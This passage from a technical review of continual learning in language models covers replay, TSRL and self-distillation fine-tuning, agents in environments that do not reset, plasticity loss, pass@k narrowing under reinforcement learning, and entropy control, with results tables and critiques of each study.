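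The largest test trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Training the model to predict another model's pretraining data instead caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because that text was new to the model.

Marek and colleagues conclude that stability and plasticity need not conflict, because a model can learn without forgetting if its training objective includes a signal to keep the old behaviour and it has enough spare capacity for the new material. To test the role of capacity, they trained models with 6 million parameters on a mix of English and Spanish, then on Spanish alone. A model first trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model first trained on 17,000 tokens per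 parameter could not do both, since a weak penalty let it forget English and a strong one stopped it from reaching the target in Spanish. Among models that were equally good before the further training, larger ones forgot less.

The conflict may therefore return when a model is nearly full. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. The robot models were probably far from full, because they were large and each attempt gave them at most one bit of information.

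However, replay did not preserve plasticity in every experiment. Dark experience replay, which also trains a model to keep its old outputs, reduced both learning and retention on libero-spatial. Hu and colleagues stored only ten attempts for this method, which may have been too few.

The evidence for the capacity argument is also narrow. It comes from SFT, nearly always with a single new task, and mostly from models with 46 million parameters or fewer. Marek and colleagues estimate spare capacity from model size and the amount of training rather than measuring it. The text that the Llama model generated from a start marker looked like web pages, scientific abstracts and code, not conversations. Using this text preserved general knowledge, but the experiment did not test whether it also preserved the model's tone or its refusals of harmful requests.

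## Agents that must learn what they cannot yet do

On-policy training usually protects old skills because it only reweights outputs that the model already produces. But when the model never solves a task, there are no successful outputs to reinforce. Demonstrations can supply the missing behaviour, but imitating them through SFT brings back much of the forgetting that reinforcement learning avoids. Two methods from 2026 are meant to use demonstrations without that forgetting. TSRL imitates them only on tasks where every attempt has failed. Self-distillation fine-tuning gives them to a second copy of the model, which then scores the first copy's attempts.

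### How often a weak model succeeds

If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of G independent attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 8 contains a success 1 − 0.999⁸ = 0.8% of the time, or about once in 125 groups. Larger groups help, but slowly:

| Success rate | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
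| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |

A model that succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts at a task needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero. If the training includes a KL penalty, the penalty still applies, so training on that prompt only pushes the model to stay close to its old behaviour.

A low success rate doesn't always stop learning. Practice on easier tasks can make success on harder ones more likely. Some environments also give partial credit, which lets GRPO rank attempts that all failed. Learning is nearly impossible only when the model lacks something it could not plausibly guess, such as a fact about an event after its training data ends.

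### When TSRL uses a demonstration

*TSRL* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), short for trigger-based supervised reinforcement learning, applies this reasoning to agents that act over many steps. In the main experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 learned to act in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores through text commands, such as washing an apple and putting it in the fridge. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a description.

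The agent makes eight attempts at each task. If at least one succeeds, training continues with GRPO alone. If all eight fail, the algorithm retrieves a stored successful demonstration and adds an SFT term to the loss:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × (−ln probability of the demonstrated action)

The added term is 4.6 if the model gives the demonstrated action a probability of 1%, and 0.7 if the probability is 50%. The weight λ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 100 training steps, and the last 50 steps use only reinforcement learning. By then the agent may have found ways of succeeding that differ from the demonstrations, and further imitation would make it less likely to use them.

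When the reward is either success or failure, the trigger activates exactly where GRPO has no signal. A prompt with both successful and failed attempts needs no demonstration, because GRPO can already learn by comparing them. The match is less exact in WebShop, where partial credit can give GRPO a signal even when no attempt fully succeeds.

Fu and colleagues first trained the agent on one environment with GRPO, then on the other with each method. Each cell shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, on the new task and then on the old one. The fixed mix adds a tenth of the SFT loss for every task throughout training.

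| Method | WebShop after ALFWorld | ALFWorld after WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.5 / −5.1 | +40.0 / −34.9 |
| GRPO | +67.2 / −0.2 | +53.8 / +0.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +57.4 / −4.1 | +60.1 / −5.6 |
| Fixed mix of GRPO and SFT | +68.5 / −3.9 | +58.1 / −5.6 |
| TSRL | +71.7 / +1.1 | +61.0 / +4.0 |

Plain GRPO caused almost no forgetting here, but on ALFWorld it gained 6.3 points less than SFT followed by GRPO. TSRL eliminated that gap and preserved the old skill. On WebShop, SFT followed by GRPO did 9.8 points worse than GRPO alone, so a full stage of imitation can also hinder learning the new task.

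WebShop also shows that the exploration limit is a matter of degree, since GRPO alone raised the agent's success rate from 2.8% to 70.0%. The starting rate was lowest on Deep Search, a set of questions whose answers take persistent web browsing to find. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model began at 0.6% on the English questions, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 6.7%. Adding demonstrations about doubled the final score, to 14.5% with SFT followed by reinforcement learning and 13.4% with TSRL.

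Fu and colleagues measured forgetting in that model with two mathematics competitions. Its average score across the two was 15.0% both before training and after reinforcement learning, 11.8% after SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and 17.8% after TSRL. Each competition has only 15 problems, so these differences are weak evidence.

### Whether TSRL forgets less than reinforcement learning

The other experiments don't support the claim that TSRL preserves old skills better than GRPO does, though the two-task results might suggest it. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned ALFWorld after WebShop, its WebShop score fell 5.2 points with GRPO and 5.0 with TSRL. TSRL did reach a higher score on ALFWorld, 83.0% against 77.6%.

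In a longer test, the agent learned ALFWorld, WebShop and then ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments on which it started at 8.5%. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Method | ScienceWorld at the end | Loss on ALFWorld | Loss on WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 31.8 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| TSRL with GRPO | 31.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| DAPO | 29.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
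| TSRL with DAPO | 31.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

With GRPO, TSRL gained 2.6 points on the new task, with slightly more forgetting. With DAPO, it gained 2.3 points, but the additional forgetting across the two old tasks exceeded that gain. All the methods started the third stage from the same saved model, so the test covers one round of TSRL and does not show whether its losses add up over several.

Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that sparse supervision limits forgetting. It bounds the loss on old tasks after T training steps by

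½ × T × (√C_RL + √C_SFT)²

Each C is the sum of the squared sizes of one kind of update, with more weight on directions that matter to old tasks. If C_RL is 1, cutting C_SFT from 4 to 0.25 reduces the upper bound by a factor of four. But a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a lower loss, and the paper assumes but does not prove that triggered supervision has a much smaller C. An agent triggers supervision often on tasks where it often fails, and the demonstrated actions are likely to be least familiar on those tasks, which tends to make each update larger.

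The schedule for λ affects TSRL's performance more than Fu and colleagues suggest when they call the method reasonably robust to this choice. When the agent learned WebShop alone, TSRL reached 69.3% with the 100-step schedule but 60.6% with a 50-step one, below plain GRPO's 64.3%. Keeping λ at 1 throughout gave 52.8%. Fu and colleagues also kept only demonstrations with full reward, which a developer with only mediocre examples could not do.

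### The same model as teacher and student

TSRL still pushes the model towards someone else's actions whenever the trigger fires. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, take the demonstration out of the training target altogether. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to follow an example in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each training step has three parts:

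1. The student, which is the current model, sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slightly older version of the same model, sees the question together with a demonstration. It reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's along the student's answer.

The objective is to minimise

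KL(student‖teacher) = average over the student's answers of ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

Shenfeld and colleagues show that SDFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each token earns a reward of ln(teacher's probability / student's probability). The reward is +1.39 for a token to which the student gave 20% and the teacher gives 80%, and −1.79 for one to which the student gave 60% and the teacher gives 10%. Computing this reward doesn't require a program that checks answers. Even a completely failed attempt gets a reward for every token, so SDFT still has a training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

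In practice, the researchers found that the opposite direction, KL(teacher‖student), worked best. SFT also minimises KL divergence in that direction, but on outside text. SDFT's stability therefore can't come from a mode-seeking objective and more probably comes from training on the student's own text.

After each update, the teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's. A teacher frozen at the starting model gave stable training but worse results, because it did not improve with the student. Using the student's current weights as the teacher made training unstable, because small random changes fed back into training.

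The method works only if the demonstration improves the teacher without moving it far from the base model. On a set of tool-use requests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chose the right call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one. The teacher could have scored 100% by copying the right call from the demonstration, but the researchers read 50 of its reasoning traces and judged all of them valid. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

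### What self-distillation gained and kept

Shenfeld and colleagues trained separate copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. They measured forgetting on the six benchmarks from *RL's Razor*. The third column shows results after a repair stage, in which the SFT model trains on-policy on general prompts with the original model as teacher. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the old benchmarks, both in percentage points.

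| New task | SFT | SFT with repair stage | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +34.1 / −12.1 | +33.9 / −5.3 | +38.1 / −1.0 |
| Tool use | +20.3 / −9.5 | +20.2 / −1.8 | +27.7 / −0.1 |
| Medicine | +5.4 / −5.3 | +5.5 / −2.9 | +10.1 / −0.1 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on all three tasks and lost very little on average. Its one larger loss came after chemistry training, when the score for following precise instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8%. Under SFT, the same score fell to 35.3%.

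The researchers chose each method's settings by new-task accuracy alone. With their best SFT setting, Joshi and colleagues taught the same model the same chemistry questions with little forgetting. Much of SDFT's advantage in stability on that task could therefore come from tuning, though its advantage in learning would remain.

A single model then learned the three skills one after another. Under SDFT it improved on each new skill and kept the earlier ones, while under SFT each skill declined soon after training moved to the next. The paper reports this only as a chart on a relative scale, where 0 is the base model's accuracy on a task and 1 is the best accuracy that either method reached. The contrast is clear, but three tasks make a short sequence, and the same small dip on the chart could be a different number of percentage points on each task.

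Shenfeld and colleagues ran the most direct test of learning something the model could not do, by teaching it new facts. They collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and generated questions about them. The base model answered none correctly, so rewarding its own correct answers would have taught it nothing. SFT on questions and answers raised the score to 80%, and SDFT raised it to 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SFT reached 80% and SDFT 98%. The SDFT teacher received both the article and the answer. When it received only the article, SDFT's main score fell from 89% to 75%.

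SDFT also improved the model's skills, beyond making it more likely to give answers it could already produce. If SDFT had only made those answers more likely, the base model would catch up when allowed many attempts at each question, but SDFT still led both the base model and SFT with 128 attempts.

### Cost, model size and other limits

SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and roughly four times as long, because the model has to generate an answer for every training example. But SDFT needs only one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs several.

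SDFT works less well with small models because they make poor teachers. On the chemistry questions, it scored below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points above it with 7 billion parameters and 7 points above it with 14 billion. All three models come from the Qwen2.5 family, so SDFT may start to outperform SFT at a different size in other families.

The student can also pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher, such as opening an answer with "Based on the text" when it has no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented this, but Shenfeld and colleagues call this fix a heuristic.

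A more basic limit is that the teacher can only demonstrate behaviour the model can produce when given an example. The researchers had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. SDFT did preserve reasoning in a model that already used it. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on medical examples without reasoning steps. SFT shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT shortened the average response only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

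SDFT also needs a demonstration for each prompt. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method, self-distillation policy optimization, in which the teacher receives feedback from the environment, such as error messages, instead of a demonstration. That would suit agents, which often get an error message even when nobody can supply a correct solution.

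### Agents whose environment does not reset

Training can also leave out situations that the agent will face in use. Most reinforcement learning for agents starts each task in a clean environment, but a deployed agent inherits the files, conversation and mistakes of its earlier tasks. If training never includes such states, the agent gets no signal about how to handle them, however well it does on single tasks.

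Froger and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *No Reset*. According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, they made continuous sessions out of two established benchmarks, GAIA2 for general assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering. Agents that scored well on isolated tasks became noticeably less reliable as context, files and earlier errors accumulated. This failure differs from catastrophic forgetting because the weights need not change during the session. Restarting the session would remove the accumulated errors, but also any useful work.

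Other experiments suggest that carrying state forward can help or hurt. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data-analysis sessions. Agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request in the late stages than in the early ones, which suggests that they explored and checked less and relied more on what they had already built. Resetting the environment once in mid-session helped on tasks where agents scored low without a reset and hurt on tasks where they scored high. Part of that pattern could be chance, since scores that are unusually low or high partly by luck tend to move toward the average on a second run.

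*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found more benefit from persistent state. It compared five research agents with and without the state left by earlier tasks. Each agent reached good solutions sooner on average when it kept that state, though the size of the advantage varied by agent and kind of task.

Froger and colleagues propose sequential reinforcement learning (Seq-RL) as a remedy. It trains the agent on sequences of tasks in one continuing session, so that the consequences of earlier actions are present when it attempts later tasks. This makes the training more fully on-policy, because the agent practises in the states that its own behaviour creates. Voss reports that Seq-RL made agents more reliable in continuous operation and that the improvement carried over to other task domains without further training. The article gives no figures for either result, so it doesn't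 show how much of the lost reliability the training restored.

*CRONOS* (2026) reports figures from a similar experiment with robots. It compared robot-control models trained with regular scene resets against models trained through longer stretches without them, then had each perform four tasks in a row. Both kinds did about equally well on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after training without regular resets and 26% after training with them, while SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. By the fourth task, the models trained without regular resets had nearly double the success rate of their counterparts for OpenVLA and about triple for SpatialVLA. Since the two kinds were about equal on the first task, the later difference seems to lie in coping with the state left behind by earlier tasks rather than in basic skill.

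The advantage also appeared on sequences that the robots had not seen in training. This transfer is narrower than the one Froger and colleagues report, because the robots were still moving objects in simulated scenes, whereas a software agent would have to apply habits learned in one kind of work to another. Success later in a session also doesn't show whether sequence training weakened skills from earlier rounds of training. Checking that would require testing the agent on the older tasks before and after sequence training.

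## Whether long training leaves a model able to learn

A model can keep its old skills and still become slow to learn new ones. Researchers have long known about this loss of plasticity in small networks, and a 2026 study found it in language models with up to 314 million parameters after very long next-token training. Larger models took longer to lose plasticity, but they eventually lost it too. The evidence from reinforcement learning is less direct. Long runs often stall, but some recover when researchers change the reference policy or the number of attempts, so a stall alone does not show that the weights have become harder to train.

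### Small networks and proposed causes

Researchers have known for more than two decades that training can make a network worse at learning. The best-known modern demonstration is *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., *Nature*, 2024). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), standard deep networks in that study lost all plasticity within a few million training steps on changing tasks. The study's remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to units that are barely active.

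The survey lists three possible causes, which do not always occur together:

- Inactive units. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens on every example, the unit's gradient is also zero, so training cannot revive it.
- Growing weights. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1%, but a weight of 1 by only 0.1%. The same steps therefore have less effect as the weights grow.
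- Falling feature rank. This is the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies. When it falls, the layer represents different inputs in similar ways, even if a new task requires telling them apart.

### Language models trained on a cycle of languages

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether larger models avoid losing the ability to learn. They trained eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into vectors. They used next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning. Each model was trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then the cycle started again with new text. The longest runs lasted 48 of these 40-billion-token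 cycles.

After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy. They measured the area under the copy's loss curve on unseen Vietnamese text during this training, which is smaller when the model learns faster. The optimizer stores running averages of past gradients, and the researchers reset it before each new language, so outdated averages cannot explain the results.

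Practice on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier for most of the models to learn. The area fell by 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest. Later it began to rise. In the two smallest models it rose from the first cycle onwards, and in the 83-million-parameter model only after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues took the lowest point of each curve as the onset of plasticity loss and fitted a power law:

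onset, in blocks of 5 billion tokens = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.8269

| Parameters | Predicted onset, in tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

Doubling a model's size delays the onset of plasticity loss by about 77% but does not prevent it. Some small commercial models are trained on far more tokens per parameter than the highest figure in the table.

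The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest model tested had 314 million parameters. They agree with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models with 1 billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent decline at that point. But the power law is based on only eight models, and two of them fit it poorly.

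The onset is only when learning starts to get worse. The 27-million-parameter model has a predicted onset of about 90 billion tokens, but it took 320 billion to become as slow at learning Vietnamese as it had been after the first cycle. The effect was small enough that the preceding language could hide it. Vietnamese was consistently easier to learn after English and harder after Japanese, so the researchers estimated the onset only from tests that followed Chinese, German or Russian.

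Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. Learning eventually slowed in the same way, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. The largest of the three, however, took 475 billion tokens to return to its early level.

None of the measured internal changes fully explained the loss of plasticity. A unit counted as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of its layer's mean. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, had no increase in dormant units after the fifth cycle. Weights usually grew, but those of the 106-million-parameter model shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while its learning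 got worse.

### A bottleneck at the output layer

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, propose another cause, in the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every possible token. Training signals have to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. To measure how much gets through, they calculate

transmission = |Wᵀg|² / |g|²

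Here W is the output layer's weight matrix, and g is the error for one token, computed by subtracting the model's probabilities from a vector that is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If training reduces W's response in the directions a new task needs, most of the network receives a weaker signal from the same error.

Ren and colleagues trained a model on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text from PubMed. Transmission fell for mathematics, programming and general question answering, and later checkpoints learned those tasks more slowly. Transmission and learning speed did not decline in the same way for PubMed text. Restoring the original output layer before training on a new task recovered part of the lost learning ability. Across their experiments, this tended to help more where transmission had fallen more (a rank correlation of 0.83).

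This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause. But the later checkpoints may also have forgotten some mathematics and programming. Restoring old weights could bring back that knowledge as well as the ability to learn, and the experiment does not fully separate the two effects.

Forgetting and plasticity can nevertheless vary independently. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) filled a 25-million-parameter model with random sequences, then taught it a new way to search graphs by updating one kind of component at a time. Updating the attention weights that determine which tokens the model draws on gave about 91% accuracy on the new task and preserved 54% of the stored sequences. Updating the attention weights that carry information from those tokens gave nearly the same accuracy but preserved only 19%.

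### Two copies with the same rewards

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning on one task affects how fast a model learns the next. The design comes from a 1967 experiment in which pairs of dogs received identical electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end each shock by pressing a panel, while the other dog's panel did nothing. Most of the dogs without control later failed to learn to escape avoidable shocks.

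Schulz used pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy played a text game in which it answered A or B on two successive turns, and both had already learned to answer "B, then A". For one copy, that sequence earned a reward 90% of the time, and any other sequence 10% of the time. The second, yoked copy received the first copy's rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty for starting with B.

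After each copy had played 512 games, Schulz kept only the copies' weights and trained them on a similar game with new answer tokens. Each copy learned the four possible sequences in separate runs. Averaged over the measurements during training, the copies that had controlled their rewards gained 4.0 percentage points more expected reward than their partners, and they did better in all eight pairs. Both kinds reached the same final level, so control affected how fast they learned. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the advantage was 3.9 points.

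A third group of copies had no reward training in the first game. The copies with control gained 3.8 points more than this group, and the yoked copies gained 0.6 points more. Rewards unrelated to the answers therefore did little harm, and most of the difference between the copies with control and the yoked copies came from the benefit of having control.

Much of that benefit could have come from practice. The copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 99% of their games, compared with 15% for the yoked copies. Copies that only imitated the answers of those with control gained 3.4 points over the group without rewards, nearly as much as the copies they imitated.

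In a second experiment, Schulz removed this difference. Both copies in each pair trained on the same prewritten answers, with two rewards in every batch of eight games. For one copy, the rewards always followed "B, then A", while for the other they followed answers chosen at random. Both then learned a new three-step task by imitation. The copy with consistent rewards gained 8.7 points more over the first eight updates and had the advantage in all 16 pairs.

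This is good evidence that how rewards are assigned can affect later learning. Schulz leaves open the possibility that the effect occurs simply because consistent rewards push the weights in one direction. The experiments were also very short and used toy games, so they do not show what happens after long reinforcement learning. Schulz's suggestion that an unreliable grader would slow a large model's later learning is still a hypothesis.

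The first experiment also shows that current performance can be a poor predictor of plasticity. On two of the four target sequences, the copies with control started with lower performance than their partners but learned faster.

### Fewer solvable problems

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26% and pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

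Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found this pattern after training three models with GRPO on about 40,000 math problems. When they tested each model on four benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose in all 12 cases, but the score with many attempts fell in 10 of them. These are the results on Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions. SELF is the researchers' own method.

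| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | pass@1 | 16.8 | 24.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | pass@256 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | pass@1 | 11.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | pass@256 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | pass@1 | 8.3 | 15.8 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | pass@256 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 57.4 |

Some successes at high k may be lucky guesses. Two of the other benchmarks come from the AIME competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that varies its guesses more is more likely to hit the right one. Lucky guesses could account for part of the starting models' advantage on those two benchmarks.

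The researchers attribute the decline to negative interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes correct answers to another less likely. For a small update, the change in the log-probability of an answer to the second problem is approximately

learning rate × advantage × (gradient of the practised answer · gradient of the other answer)

The dot product is positive if the same weight changes make both answers more likely, and negative if rewarding one correct answer makes the other less likely. To track this effect, Nguyen, La and colleagues saved four of the starting model's answers to each training problem. The correct ones became less and less likely as training continued. Checkpoints with more interference also had larger drops in pass@128.

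The process can reinforce itself, because GRPO cannot learn from a problem when all attempts at it fail. Most of the signal often comes from problems the model already solves, while rare solutions become rarer. For example, the Qwen models could solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, so training made code less common, even though code had originally been more accurate on Minerva.

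This narrowing differs from the plasticity loss in the language experiment. The model might still learn a lost solution quickly from a demonstration. But during reinforcement learning the practical result is similar, because the model has fewer problems it can learn from.

SELF trains only on problems for which the model's most probable answer is wrong. It also penalises KL(base‖new) to discourage the model from abandoning the starting model's answers. With many attempts, SELF beat GRPO in all 12 combinations and the starting model in nine. Since SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, these results do not show how much each contributed.

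In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined the choice of problems more closely by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on different parts of the MATH dataset. On OlympiadBench, a test of competition problems, pass@128 was 68.8% before training, 66.4% after 512 steps on easy problems and 69.9% after 512 steps on hard ones. When training on the hard problems continued to 2,048 steps, the overall score fell, but the score on problems the starting model had never solved kept rising.

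A model can therefore learn to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve old ones, and the overall result depends on the mix of problems in the test. This may explain why long reinforcement learning seems to widen a model's abilities in unfamiliar subjects, where it could solve few problems to begin with, and to narrow them in mathematics. The "hard" set included only problems that a trained model could eventually solve, so the experiment does not show that training can teach a model to solve hard problems in general.

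The same study suggests that on-policy reinforcement learning relies mostly on features the model already has, which helps to preserve old skills but can make it slow to learn problems that require new features. The study compared trained models with linear approximations, which assume that the model responds to weight changes throughout training as it did at the start. The approximations were accurate for four models trained with reinforcement learning (KL divergences of 0.04 to 0.13) but not for two trained with SFT (12.7 and 17.9).

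### Prolonged training and resets

The 2025 paper on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is more optimistic than *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. It argues that a model can learn to solve new kinds of problems if training lasts long enough. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from its fixed reference and can eventually outweigh the reward. ProRL periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy, as iterative GRPO does, and also resets the optimizer; if a stall ends after these resets, it was not a loss of plasticity.

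The other main obstacle is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. With two possible answers, entropy is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50%, and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. As entropy falls, the attempts in a GRPO group become more alike, so there are fewer differences in reward to learn from.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate report from NVIDIA, describes how these methods worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. To maintain entropy, they sampled answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and let each update raise a token's probability further than GRPO normally allows. A high temperature alone only delayed the collapse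 in entropy. They also left out prompts on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and kept a small KL penalty.

Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. The model's average score rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The second run provides the clearest evidence for resets. Scores had begun to fall at the end of the first run but improved again after a reset that left the other settings unchanged. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as new data or more attempts per prompt, so their separate effect is unclear. Resets may also increase forgetting because they allow more drift.

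Resets did not prevent a later plateau. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, started from a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. They continued training in two ways, with 16 attempts per prompt as before or with 512:

| Training | Additional hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3,000 steps | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per prompt | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
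| 512 attempts per prompt | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 attempts per prompt | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Their explanation is that an update can lower the probability of correct options that did not appear among the attempts. An option with a 1% probability is missing from 85% of groups of 16 attempts, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. The gains were small, and the runs with 512 attempts also used a higher learning rate. Still, the model could learn more from better data, so its plateau was not a complete loss of plasticity.

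Later work tries to control entropy more precisely. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), GRPO improved very little after the first 100,000 training samples. Entrocraft, a method that lowers entropy gradually along a planned line, kept improving the model up to 400,000 samples. Too much entropy was also harmful, since another method lost performance after 300,000 samples when its entropy rose out of control.

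*Long-MDR* (2026), a study of research agents, intervenes only when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising, which it treats as a sign of collapse. It then restarts training from the last checkpoint before the collapse, with a stronger incentive for varied outputs and a lower learning rate. This avoids pushing the model to explore when its entropy is falling only because it has found better answers. Returning to an earlier checkpoint may rescue a training run, but it doesn't show that the collapsed model could have recovered.

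### Training that prepares a model to learn

Too much SFT can leave a model poorly prepared for reinforcement learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model given 5.8 epochs of SFT before GRPO. Between steps 50 and 200 of GRPO, its pass@10 fell from 52.7% to 17.6%. Its eight attempts at each prompt had become nearly identical, which left almost no signal to learn from. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) likewise reports that overtrained models gained less from reinforcement learning, and their weights changed less even though their gradients were larger.

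A model that starts with a higher score has less room to improve, so a smaller gain does not always mean lower plasticity. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a model that skipped SFT gained the most from reinforcement learning, 25.3 points, but its low starting score of 46.7 limited its final score.

Developers can apply weight decay as a remedy during pretraining. It shrinks every weight at each step by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times a chosen decay value. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no other updates would shrink over 1,000 steps by about 10% at the usual decay value of 0.1 and by 63% at a value of 1.0.

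Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay values, then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On reasoning tasks, the best value was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 made the latter model slightly worse at predicting text (its loss rose from 2.609 to 2.621) but better after fine-tuning. A developer who chose the weight decay by pretraining loss alone would therefore have picked the less adaptable model.

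These experiments measured the final score on each new task, which can reflect a better starting point as well as faster learning. They also used SFT rather than reinforcement learning, and they stopped long before plasticity loss would be expected. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' power law predicts that this loss begins at about 1,800 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters. The law is based on models that all used a weight decay of 0.1. Stronger weight decay might delay the onset, but showing this would require repeating the language cycles with higher values.

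## A small model updated every night for up to a year

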